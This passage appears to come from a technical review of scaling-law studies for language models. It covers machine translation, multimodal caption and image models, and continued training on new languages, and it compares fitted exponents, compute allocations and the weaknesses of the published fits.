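Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, kept the model at 3 billion parameters and varied the pre-training data, which was web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or a mixture. They fine-tuned the model at several points in pre-training to translate from English. The translation loss fell as E + A/D_p^α, where D_p is the amount of pre-training data. Pre-training helped most when the model had few translations to learn from. With the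 full translation datasets, of up to 21 billion tokens, it helped little or not at all compared with training on translations alone.

### When lower loss does not bring better translations

Early results suggested that translation quality could be predicted from loss. Gordon and colleagues found that BLEU rose exponentially as loss (L) fell, roughly as Ce^(−kL), although the relation was noisy below a BLEU of about 15. They used this relation to estimate that $60,000 of new Tagalog or Swahili translations, which would about double the existing datasets, would add 10 to 15 points of BLEU. Bansal's group found a nearly linear relation between BLEU and loss when they added data.

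Ghorbani's group found a relation of this kind only on test sets with naturally written targets. On sets with translated targets, loss kept falling as models grew, but BLEU scores dropped beyond a certain size. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, showed the same pattern. The largest models scored below mid-sized ones throughout training, so overtraining was not the cause. At the same loss, models with enlarged encoders translated better than models with enlarged decoders. A developer who followed the loss law and put most new parameters in the decoder could therefore get worse translations than expected from the loss.

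Isik and colleagues found a similar gap when the pre-training text was a poor match for the task. When a model was pre-trained on English alone and fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English–French translations, its BLEU score rose at first, then fluctuated or fell as pre-training continued. The loss kept following its scaling law. COMET, another learned measure, followed the same pattern as BLEU. The model wasn't losing points for translations that were too short, so BLEU fell because fewer word sequences matched the reference translations.

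The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Pre-training on German or Romanian alone also broke the BLEU trend for English–French, while pre-training on French alone did not, which suggests that the model needs pre-training text in the language it will translate into. But for English–German, even pre-training on French or Romanian alone caused no break. Isik and colleagues propose scoring the match by how much of the pre-training text is in the task's two languages. French-only text gets the lowest possible score for English–German, yet BLEU scaled normally there, so a low score can at most suggest a possible problem. They advise developers to track BLEU or COMET directly and to treat a trend that does not fit a smooth curve as a sign of unsuitable data.

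### Decoder-only and speech translation models

A decoder-only model uses one network to read the source sentence and write the translation, so researchers don't have to divide its parameters between an encoder and a decoder. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, trained six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on eight European languages. Hoffmann's formula fitted the models' losses well. When the researchers fitted it without the largest model, it still predicted that model's loss closely, but the prediction became less accurate as they left out more models. A law based on model size alone did worse, and missed the largest model's loss even when fitted to all five smaller ones.

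The curves also differed between language pairs and between general and financial text, so Caillaut and colleagues advise against using a law for English–French to predict English–German. This supports the earlier finding that the shape of the law carries over more reliably than its constants. They also concluded that longer training was often a better use of compute than a larger model. They estimated that their 160-million-parameter model would match the 410-million one with about twice the data. However, they trained on about 210 billion tokens drawn from a collection of 29 billion, so each sentence appeared about seven times on average. Because the additional data was mostly repetition, their law may not describe the effect of adding new sentence pairs.

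In all the averages Caillaut and colleagues report, BLEU rose with model size. On financial text, BLEU rose from 49 for the 160-million-parameter model to 58 for the largest, but a metric that scores translations without a human reference fell slightly, from 81.8 to 81.4. The researchers attribute the drop to the metric, which was trained mainly on general text.

In speech translation, the input is a recording instead of text. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, trained encoder-decoder models of 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. They split the parameters equally between the encoder and decoder, the condition under which Ghorbani's law reduces to one power law in total size. They fitted BLEU, rather than the loss, as a power of model size. For English speech to German text, BLEU rose from 16.6 with 1 billion parameters to 28.9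 with 9 billion, an exponent of about 0.25. This trend must eventually flatten, because BLEU cannot exceed 100.

The amount of translation data predicted BLEU much less well, explaining only about 55% of the variation. For English to German, adding data even lowered the score of a 1-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the model was too small for all the languages and tasks it had to learn. For Japanese to English, the training set contained just one hour of translated speech, and BLEU barely improved as the model grew. Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger model cannot make up for too few examples of the task. Their results support using power laws for model size in a multimodal task but can't show whether the loss exponents from text translation also hold for speech, because the team did not fit a law to the loss.

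## Scaling laws for images and captions

A captioning model's loss, like a translation model's, is an average over text tokens. Other multimodal models generate images, and their loss measures errors in the image. Papers use terms such as "vision loss" and "multimodal loss" for either kind of loss, so comparing a scaling law with one for text requires checking which loss it describes.

### The case for a common law

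*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gave the first broad evidence that the scaling laws for text carry over to images. It compared transformers that predicted text, images, video, or images paired with text. In every case the loss fell as a power law towards a constant floor, and the exponent relating the best model size to compute was similar. Kaplan's earlier paper had only conjectured that the results for text would extend this far. However, several people worked on both papers, and both appeared before Hoffmann's group corrected the estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data for text. A bias in the shared methods could have affected the exponents for this allocation in the same way for all kinds of data. The results are therefore better evidence that loss follows the same form across these kinds of data than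 that the best allocation is the same.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied models that each learn several kinds of data, all converted into discrete tokens. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the interaction between two kinds. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) extended this law in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They explain that one kind of data can contain information that helps with another, but the two also compete for the same parameters, and the competition can outweigh the help. A larger model has more parameters for both, so the harm should shrink as models grow.

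### Text and captions in the same models

Shukor and colleagues made an unusually clean comparison of text and captions, because both sets of exponents come from the same models. Their main type of model cut each image into small patches and passed them through a single linear layer, with no separate image encoder, into the decoder that also processed the text. It produced only text. The models had 0.3 to 4 billion parameters and trained on 250 million to 400 billion tokens. The default training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents containing images and 10% plain text.

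The group then measured each model's loss on unseen examples of each kind and fitted Hoffmann's formula to each set of losses. The text and caption laws therefore come from the same parameter counts, learning-rate schedules and range of runs, so none of these can explain a difference between the two laws.

| Data used for testing | α (size) | β (data) | Floor E | Compute exponent above the floor | Slope of the whole loss |
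|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.308 | 0.338 | 2.222 | 0.161 | 0.042 |
| Captions | 0.311 | 0.339 | 1.569 | 0.162 | 0.061 |
| Documents containing images | 0.297 | 0.338 | 1.966 | 0.158 | 0.046 |

The compute exponent above the floor, αβ/(α+β), is almost identical for text and captions, although the slopes of the whole loss look very different. (The paper's running text gives the caption slope as 0.046 in one place, but that is the figure for documents containing images.)

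Most of the difference between the slopes comes from the lower loss floor for captions. The slope of the whole loss is the compute exponent times the reducible share of the loss, so a slope of 0.061 corresponds to a caption loss of about 2.51, of which 0.95 is reducible, and a slope of 0.042 corresponds to a text loss of about 3.01, of which 0.78 is reducible. If captions kept their reducible loss but had the higher floor of text, their slope would be about 0.048. By this estimate, the lower floor explains about two thirds of the gap, and the rest comes from the models having more reducible loss left on captions.

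The law for the average loss also predicted the results of a model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any in the fit, with an average error of 0.55%. The separate exponents are less certain. When the group refitted the law to 100 random resamples of its runs, α had a standard deviation of 0.10 and β of 0.03. The group attributes the larger uncertainty in α to having fewer model sizes than amounts of data. The difference between 0.308 and 0.311 is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The match may still be meaningful, because errors in two estimates from the same models are probably correlated.

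### Whether the training mixture changes the exponents

Shukor and colleagues also trained 76 models on each of four mixtures and fitted a law to the average loss for each one.

| Captions / documents with images / plain text | α | β | Floor E | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 0.301 | 0.335 | 1.906 | 0.527 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.328 | 0.348 | 1.965 | 0.518 |
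| 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.253 | 0.338 | 1.847 | 0.572 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.259 | 0.354 | 1.836 | 0.582 |

The size exponent α ranges from 0.253 to 0.328, which would affect a developer's choice of model size. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be 36 times larger for the mixture with 40% captions but 56 times larger for the one with 20%. Shukor and colleagues suggest that when image tokens are common, longer training lowers the loss faster than a larger model does.

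The pattern is irregular, though. The mixtures with 45% and 40% captions have almost the same allocation exponent, even though the first has 1.19 image tokens per text token and the second has 0.65. The exponent changes most between the mixtures with 40% and 30% captions, whose ratios of image to text tokens are similar, at 0.65 and 0.59. α also varies across the mixtures by less than its standard deviation of 0.10. The two mixtures with the lowest α also have the lowest floors, which could happen if the fit offset a lower α with a lower floor. These runs are therefore weak evidence that the mixture changes the exponents.

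In their own law, Khandelwal and colleagues assume that it does not. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, their law for two kinds of data is

L = E + A/[N × e^(c(1−h))]^α + B/[D × e^(v(1−h))]^β

Here D is the amount of data of the kind being tested, h is its share of the mixture, and 1 − h is the share of the other kind. The constant c measures competition for parameters, and v measures how much the other kind of data helps or hurts learning. Changing the mixture multiplies N and D by fixed factors but does not change α or β, much as Fernandes and colleagues found for translation. For images, c was −0.85, so a model trained on 10% images has the image loss of a model less than half its size, before counting any effect on the data term.

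The group fitted this law to 268 runs on text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They tested it on three new runs, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model and 200 billion training tokens. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. A law with fixed exponents can therefore predict losses well for quite different mixtures, although this does not rule out small changes in the exponents.

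### Studies that found different allocations

Several studies from 2026 found that the best balance between model size and data is different for images than for text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to predict the next token of text and to generate images by diffusion, in which a model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. The loss for images was the squared error of the model's predictions. At each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

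In dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.47 for text but only as C^0.37 for images. The best amount of data grew as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. Dividing each data exponent by its size exponent gives the rate at which data should grow with model size N. The ratio of image data to text data should therefore grow as N^0.57, or 14-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters and 51-fold as it grows from 1 billion to 1 trillion. No single schedule for increasing model size and data would then be best for both. Sparse models narrowed the difference, with size exponents of 0.41 for text and 0.36 for images. The forecasts for 1 trillion parameters rest on a small difference between exponents and extend far beyond the sizes of the models trained.

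Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, found a much smaller effect in models that read images but write only text. They trained sparse models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. The size exponent for plain text stayed near 0.65 in every mixture. The exponent for image-text data fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the mixture went from 10 to 30 image-text tokens per 100 text tokens. As the share of image-text data rises, somewhat more of any extra compute should therefore go to data rather than to larger models.

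The models trained on these two mixtures saw 25 billion and 75 billion image-text tokens, so the fits covered different budgets as well as different mixtures. A second method of estimating the exponents from the same runs also showed a fall, but the choice of method can matter as much as the mixture. A follow-up paper, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), estimated the exponent for plain text with both methods and got 0.65 and 0.58, a difference slightly larger than the shift between the mixtures.

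The exponent of 0.65 may also be too high, because all six models used the same warm-up of 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. In Porian's text experiments, shortening the warm-up for small models lowered the exponent by about 0.1. Comparing text with image-text data within Wu's experiment is therefore more informative than comparing Wu's text exponent with Hoffmann's.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, tested whether the image encoder changes the allocation. They trained two families of sparse models on the same data. One used SigLIP 2, an encoder pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, and the other received image patches directly. For plain text, the size exponents were almost the same, at 0.422 with the encoder and 0.427 without it. For image-text data, they were 0.464 with the encoder and 0.570 without it, a difference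 well outside the estimated uncertainty ranges. A decoder without an encoder has to learn to interpret images as well as produce text, which may be why it benefits more from extra parameters.

The models without an encoder started behind but improved faster as compute increased. At the largest budget in the fit, they still needed about 1.6 times as much compute as the models with an encoder to reach the same image-text loss. Chen and colleagues' curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 operations, beyond the range they measured, and at a much larger budget for captions alone. The fits describe only the later part of training. Without an encoder, the image-text loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The best models at every budget had already passed this drop, so a fit to shorter runs would give a different curve.

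Khandelwal and colleagues converted pictures into discrete tokens and trained sparse models to predict them in the same way as words. The exponents for images were α = 0.50 and β = 0.51, compared with 0.34 for both exponents for text. Image loss therefore falls faster, but the allocation is balanced for both images and text because α and β are nearly equal in each.

| Study and model type | What the image-side loss measures | Size exponent, text | Size exponent, image side |
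|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense, no encoder | Caption text | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, no encoder | Text accompanying pictures | about 0.65 | 0.686 to 0.622 |
| Chen and colleagues, sparse, pretrained encoder | Text accompanying pictures | 0.422 | 0.464 |
| Chen and colleagues, sparse, no encoder | Text accompanying pictures | 0.427 | 0.570 |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Generated pictures | 0.47 | 0.37 |
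| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Generated pictures | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse | Image tokens and caption text | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exponents for plain text range from 0.41 to about 0.65, even though the models learned from similar kinds of text. The compute exponents above the floor also vary, from about 0.10 for text in Chen's study to 0.16 in Shukor's and 0.17 in Khandelwal's. Comparing one study's text exponent with another's image exponent could easily create or hide a large difference. Comparisons within a row avoid most of this problem.

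### What an image encoder does to the comparison

Shukor and colleagues also studied late fusion, in which an image encoder processes the picture before the decoder receives it. They trained all parts of these models from scratch. The average loss fell with a slope of 0.049, the same as in models without an encoder, but the size exponent was higher, at 0.636 instead of 0.526. In Chen's experiment, including an encoder lowered the exponent for image-text data.

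How the papers count compute may explain part of this conflict. Shukor's N covers only the decoder, but the compute also includes the encoder, and the exponents for size and data sum to 1.10 instead of 1. The fitted α and β alone would give a size exponent of about 0.54. Chen and colleagues counted only the decoder's compute in their main analysis and found that including the encoder's did not change their conclusions.

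The encoders also started from different points. Chen's models used an encoder that had already been trained to interpret pictures, so the data exponent describes learning on top of that earlier training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) supports this explanation. In a small model, an encoder with random starting values extracted no more information from pictures over 8 billion tokens of training than a single linear layer did. A pretrained encoder of the same design extracted much more from some kinds of image.

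Starting from a pretrained language model gives a smaller advantage on captions than on plain text or documents containing images. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models that started from DCLM-1B, a language model that had already seen more than 2 trillion text tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on caption loss after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they might need up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and documents containing images.

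### Predicting captions and generating pictures

The training objective may explain why Tong's results differ so much from Shukor's. When the loss covers only text, image-text data favours model growth about as much as plain text does, and sometimes more. When the loss covers generated pictures, Tong's results favour adding data over enlarging the model. A caption has perhaps a dozen words, many of them predictable from grammar and common phrases that also occur in plain text. A picture contains far more detail, which a model has to learn mostly from other pictures.

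Khandelwal and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the objective matters. Their image loss combined two tasks, captioning images and generating images from captions. On the combined loss, text appeared to interfere with learning about images, with v = −0.583. When they refitted part of the law to each task separately, v was +0.400 for captioning, a benefit that the combined loss had hidden, and −0.716 for image generation. If half of a mixture is text, these values affect the data term as much as having 22% more image data for captioning but 30% less for image generation.

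This refit let the constants and interaction terms differ between the two tasks, but not α and β. It therefore shows that text affects the two tasks differently, but doesn't test whether their exponents differ. Khandelwal's balanced allocation for images also differs from Tong's, which favors data, even though both groups trained models to generate images. Either the difference between diffusion and token prediction or the caption text in Khandelwal's loss could explain the mismatch. Separating these explanations would require training the same models on both tasks over the same range and fitting each task's exponents independently.

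The exponents can differ even when both losses cover only text. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) reports fitted data exponents of 0.894 for captions and about 0.62 for text, using models with a pretrained image encoder. The objective can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

Image generation also shows how a high floor, or irreducible loss, can hide fast improvement. Khandelwal's exponents imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 16 times the compute for images and 59 times for text. But the floor is 5.67 for images and 1.91 for text. At hypothetical total losses of 6.2 for images and 2.5 for text, the log-log slopes of total loss against compute would be 0.022 and 0.040 in magnitude. With a fit that omits the floor, text would appear to improve faster, although its reducible loss falls more slowly.

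### How much of the caption loss depends on the picture

A captioning model can lower its loss just by getting better at predicting language. A scaling law for captions could therefore resemble one for text because both mostly measure the same skill. In their follow-up, Wu and colleagues tested how much pictures contribute by training pairs of models on identical text in the same order. One model in each pair received the pictures, while the other received blank padding of the same length.

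On plain text, models trained with pictures and models trained with blanks in their place performed almost identically, and their loss above the floor scaled with the same compute exponent, 0.198. On text accompanying pictures, the models with blanks had a higher loss, and the gap grew from 3.35% to 8.09% over a 24-fold increase in compute, roughly as C^0.26. The pictures therefore made the slope of the total loss about 0.014 steeper. Some of the data consisted of long documents containing images, where the surrounding text may make the pictures less useful than they are for captions.

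Ge and colleagues trained models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters and no image encoder, then measured how much pictures helped by replacing each test picture with a plain grey one. Compared with the grey picture, the real one lowered the loss by 18% to 25% on captions but only 6% to 8% on scanned documents. One model's loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but the real picture never lowered it by more than 0.11, so almost all of the improvement came from better language prediction.

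The group also shuffled the patches of each picture, which keeps colours and textures but destroys their arrangement. On captions, the models learned to use colours and textures within the first billion tokens. They learned to use the arrangement more slowly, and larger models were no better at it. Two models reached almost the same loss, 1.432 and 1.433, but differed in how much they used the arrangement. A lower caption loss is therefore not a reliable sign that a model interprets pictures better.

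These were small models early in their training. Larger public models without encoders, such as Gemma 4 12B, obtained about ten times as much information from the arrangement of document images, so the share of the loss that depends on pictures can rise a lot. Pretrained encoders also raise it. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy on the digits in answers about documents. Seeing the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with a pretrained encoder, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points without one.

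A lower loss does not always bring better captions. Shukor and colleagues found that sparse models reached a lower loss than dense ones with the same number of active parameters. They then fine-tuned three models with 1.5 billion parameters and scored their captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The sparse model scored highest on pictures containing text, at 55.7 against 53.8 for the dense model without an encoder. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the sparse model scored lowest of the three, at 69.6 against 72.0 for the same dense model.

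## Model size or data when a language model learns a new language

A language model that learns Chinese after English still predicts the next token of text, whereas a captioning model has to learn to use a new kind of input, so the scaling laws for text should have a better chance of carrying over to a new language. Developers usually continue training a model that already knows English, and how much that earlier training helps may depend on the model's size. If it does, the best balance between a larger model and more Chinese text could differ from that for a model trained from scratch.

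### Measuring earlier training in units of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed the value of pre-training as an amount of data. They trained some transformers from scratch on Python code, and others first on English text and then on Python. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after seeing D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount, D_T, is the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the English text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python.

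As long as Python was scarce, the transferred data followed a power law in both the amount of Python and the number of parameters outside the embeddings:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies D_T, the benefit from its English training, by 2.4. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the English training becomes less valuable relative to the Python. Because the exponent 0.38 is about twice 0.18, a tenfold larger model raises D_T about as much as 100 times as much Python does. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving.

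Hernandez and colleagues also tried pre-training on an equal mix of text and non-Python code. This lowered the exponent for D_F to 0.096 but left the exponent for model size at 0.38. They suggested replacing the dataset size in Kaplan's formula with D_T, which would make the data penalty depend on model size. They could not complete this law because Kaplan's formula fitted their from-scratch Python runs too poorly.

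Pre-training could hurt performance when there was plenty of Python data. The smallest pre-trained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to come within about 1% of the best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, but they had done little tuning for large datasets and thought better settings might fix it. They also tested only transfer to Python, which is much further from English than French is.

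### Teaching English models Chinese

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, measured transfer between two human languages with far more data. At each of 40 model sizes, from about 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters, they trained one model on English and another on Chinese from scratch, then continued training the English model on Chinese. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest continued model was trained on 110 billion tokens of English and then 110 billion of Chinese.

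The continued models had a lower Chinese loss throughout. The largest one needed 70 billion Chinese tokens to reach the loss that its counterpart trained from scratch reached after 110 billion. Across the experiment, starting from English saved 25% to 50% of the compute. Zheng and colleagues then fitted curves to the lowest loss at each level of compute:

From scratch: L = 33.70 × C^−0.0579

Continued from English: L = 31.96 × C^−0.0575

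The exponents are almost the same, so English training lowered the curve without noticeably changing its slope. At 10^21 operations, the curves give a loss of 2.05 for a model trained from scratch and 1.98 for a continued model, which would need about 44% less compute to match the model trained from scratch. In this respect, the text scaling law carried over to learning a new language, with only the constant changed. But neither curve includes a term for irreducible loss, so the comparison could miss a difference in how fast the reducible loss falls.

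The savings cover only the compute spent on Chinese. The English run used as much compute as the full Chinese run, so a developer saves compute only if the English model already exists. Keeping the model's English also takes extra compute. When Zheng and colleagues trained an English model with 1.4 billion parameters on Chinese alone, its English loss rose from 2.40 to 3.68. Mixing in some English data prevented most of this increase, and the final Chinese loss depended on the compute spent on Chinese, whether English made up 1% of the mixture or 80%. With 30% English, the same amount of Chinese training takes 1.43 times the total compute, which would shrink a saving of 40% to about 14%.

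The group also continued training the 1.4-billion-parameter English model on French and on Russian, and its benchmark scores improved in both languages. The scores rose most in French, probably because French shares many words and grammatical structures with English.

### A data penalty that depends on model size

To describe the effects of size and data separately, Zheng and colleagues followed the idea from the Python experiments and added model size to the data penalty in Hoffmann's formula:

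L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B′/(D^β′ × N^γ)

Here D counts only Chinese tokens. A positive γ means that a larger model benefits more from the same Chinese text, as it would if it had more useful knowledge to carry over from English. The group took E, A and α from the models trained from scratch and refitted only the data penalty.

| Training | E | A | α | B or B′ | β or β′ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
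| From scratch | 1.55 | 420.0 | 0.40 | 719.5 | 0.30 | none |
| Continued from English | 1.55 | 420.0 | 0.40 | 433.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion Chinese tokens, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by 0.019% when the model is trained from scratch and by 0.042% when it has already been trained on English. A 1% increase in data lowers the loss by 0.078% from scratch and by 0.061% after English. English training therefore more than doubles the effect of extra size in this fit, but the same percentage increase in data still lowers the loss more. This matters for the contrast that Spravil and colleagues draw with captioning.

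The evidence for the new term is modest. Adding it reduced the fitting error on the continued runs from 0.0108 to 0.0093, but raised the error on the runs from scratch from 0.0090 to 0.0094. The new formula's best fit can't be worse than Hoffmann's, because setting γ to zero gives Hoffmann's formula. The search for the constants must therefore have missed the best fit on the runs from scratch, where the increase in error is about a quarter of the improvement on the continued runs.

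### How to divide the compute

With a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty in proportion to N^β′, but it also uses its data better, which lowers the penalty in proportion to N^γ. Balancing the net effect against the size penalty gives

N ∝ C^(β′/(α+β′−γ)) and D ∝ C^((α−γ)/(α+β′−γ))

With the fitted constants, Zheng and colleagues obtained these optima:

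| Training | Best model size | Best number of Chinese tokens | At 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.324 C^0.429 | 0.514 C^0.571 | 0.33 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| Continued from English | 4.79 C^0.385 | 0.035 C^0.615 | 0.58 billion parameters, 290 billion tokens |

At 10^21 operations, the best continued model is about 1.8 times as large as the best model trained from scratch and sees a little over half as much Chinese. This supports the researchers' conclusion that continued training favours a larger model over a larger dataset. But the best model size grows more slowly with compute in continued training, with an exponent of 0.385 instead of 0.429. Given ten times the compute, a developer training from scratch should make the model 2.7 times larger, while one continuing from English should make it only 2.4 times larger and put more of the increase into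 data.

The two curves for model size cross near 4 × 10^26 operations, at about 80 billion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, the best continued model would be the smaller of the two. The crossing is far beyond the experiment's range, as the largest runs used just under 4 × 10^21 operations.

The two changes in the data penalty have opposite effects on how compute is split between model size and data. Lowering the data exponent from 0.30 to 0.20 gives data a larger share of any new compute and, on its own, would reduce the exponent for model size to 0.333. The new γ raises that exponent to 0.385.

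Zheng and colleagues warn that the preference for larger models may not hold when a large model has had too little training in its first language. Every English run used 20 tokens per parameter, so their larger models had also seen more English. γ therefore combines the benefit of size with the benefit of extra English training.

### Why the published optimum is a poor guide

At a budget of 10^21 operations, the recommended allocations are about 1,500 Chinese tokens per parameter when training from scratch and 500 when training after English. No run in the experiment used more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 0.33 billion parameters was trained on fewer than 7 billion Chinese tokens, while the formula for training from scratch gives 500 billion for a model of that size. Under Hoffmann's rule of thumb, the same budget would instead be spent on a model with 2.9 billion parameters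 and 58 billion tokens.

Another difficulty is that if every model finishes at the fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the final losses alone cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The fit has to use losses taken partway through the runs, before the learning rate had finished falling. Hoffmann's group had criticised Kaplan's group for using such losses.

The published constants also fail to reproduce the main result. For the model with 5.5 billion parameters, the measured loss was the same after 70 billion tokens of continued training as after 110 billion tokens from scratch, but the constants give 2.09 and 1.95. At the recommended allocations for 10^21 operations, they give 2.12 for the continued model and 1.94 for the one trained from scratch, although the continued model should have the lower loss. Rounding the exponents to two decimals can explain much of this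 error, but not all.

The measured saving in compute does not depend on these constants and is much better supported than the allocation. The Python experiments also support the claim that larger models transfer more. The difference between 0.385 and 0.429 has no comparable support and is too uncertain to plan a large training run around.

### When starting afresh is better

Since β′ is smaller than β, the formula implies that a model trained from scratch will eventually overtake a continued one of the same size. With the published constants, this would happen after about 10 billion tokens for the largest model, but Zheng and colleagues did not see it happen within 110 billion. Longpre and colleagues did see it in longer runs, using models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

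Longpre and colleagues started from a checkpoint, a saved model that had already trained on about 420 languages. They continued training it on one language at a time and compared it with a new model trained only on that language. At 2 billion parameters, the continued model performed better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They do not explain why the languages differed.

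They also fitted a power law for the compute at which the new model catches up, using several model sizes. The exponent is 1.65, but the paper gives two different constants. With the formula C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65, a new model with 2 billion parameters catches up at about 206 billion tokens, within the measured range. With the other constant, 10,283,128, it catches up at 1.9 trillion tokens, so that constant is probably a mistake.

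With the first constant, the number of tokens at the crossing grows as N^0.65. It is about 130 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters and 400 billion for one with 5.5 billion. Zheng and colleagues may never have seen the continued models fall behind because all their runs stopped well before these points. The comparison is loose, because Zheng and colleagues' checkpoints knew mainly English and had seen at most 110 billion tokens. Longpre and colleagues' multilingual checkpoint had probably seen 1 trillion, the figure in their appendix, although their main text says 1 billion. They caution that a different mixture or amount of earlier training would move the crossing.

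A developer with 50 billion tokens of a language and a suitable checkpoint should therefore usually continue training the checkpoint. With a trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model, training from scratch would probably give a lower loss.

### How the exponents vary by language

Longpre and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each of six languages under three conditions. In the first, each language had its own vocabulary and the models trained only on that language. The second used a vocabulary shared by many languages, and the third added multilingual training data. In each fit, model size and data have the same exponent.

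| Language | Distinct tokens available | Own vocabulary, one language | Shared vocabulary, one language | Shared vocabulary, many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

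These exponents do not measure how easy each language is to learn. French appears to scale much better than English with separate vocabularies, but the order reverses with a shared vocabulary. The exponents in the last column are low, but the fitted floor there is zero for every language except Chinese, and a lower floor generally produces a lower exponent. Swahili has a floor of zero in all three fits, and its models had to train on the same text many times. Longpre and colleagues also plotted the best loss at each level of compute for models trained on a single language, and the curves were nearly parallel.

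The fits use the same exponent for model size and data, so the best model size always grows as C^0.5, where C is compute. They therefore cannot show whether the best split of compute between model size and data differs by language.

The definition of D, the amount of training data, mattered more than the exponents. The group first applied Hoffmann's formula to multilingual models by counting only tokens in the language being tested. This version predicted poorly on held-out runs that included the largest models, with an R^2 of −0.99, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. The group's own law, which adds a weighted count of tokens in other languages and discounts repeated text, reached 0.89. With the discount but without the other languages, the score was −0.75, so most of the improvement came from counting the other languages. Hoffmann's formula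 can thus carry over to multilingual training, but only with a different definition of D.

### What it costs to add languages

A model that serves many languages has to fit them all into the same parameters. Longpre and colleagues measured the cost by training models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitting

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

where K is the number of languages and D_t is the number of tokens in each. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that languages compete for parameters. The negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help.

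Serving r times as many languages at the same loss requires multiplying the model size by r^(φ/α) and the total data by r^(1+ψ/β). Doubling the number of languages takes about 18% more parameters and 66% more tokens. Quadrupling it takes a model 1.4 times as large, 2.74 times as many tokens and 3.8 times as much compute, with 32% less text per language. Data grows more than model size because each new language needs its own text.

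This is compatible with another of the group's findings, that a larger model offsets the harm from extra languages better than more tokens do, because that finding compares small increases in model size and data for a fixed number of languages.

The multipliers imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. For a fixed set of languages, the best model size would then grow only as C^0.25, compared with C^0.5 in the fits for single languages, so the allocation exponent in this one study depends heavily on the formula. The compute estimates also assume that new text is available, which is often untrue for the languages developers would add. Swahili has 770 million distinct tokens, so most of a large training budget would go to repeated text.

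### Which languages help one another

A simpler law would ignore most of the interactions between languages. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages. They grouped the languages into five families and fitted a law to each family i:

L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) × p_i^(−g_i)

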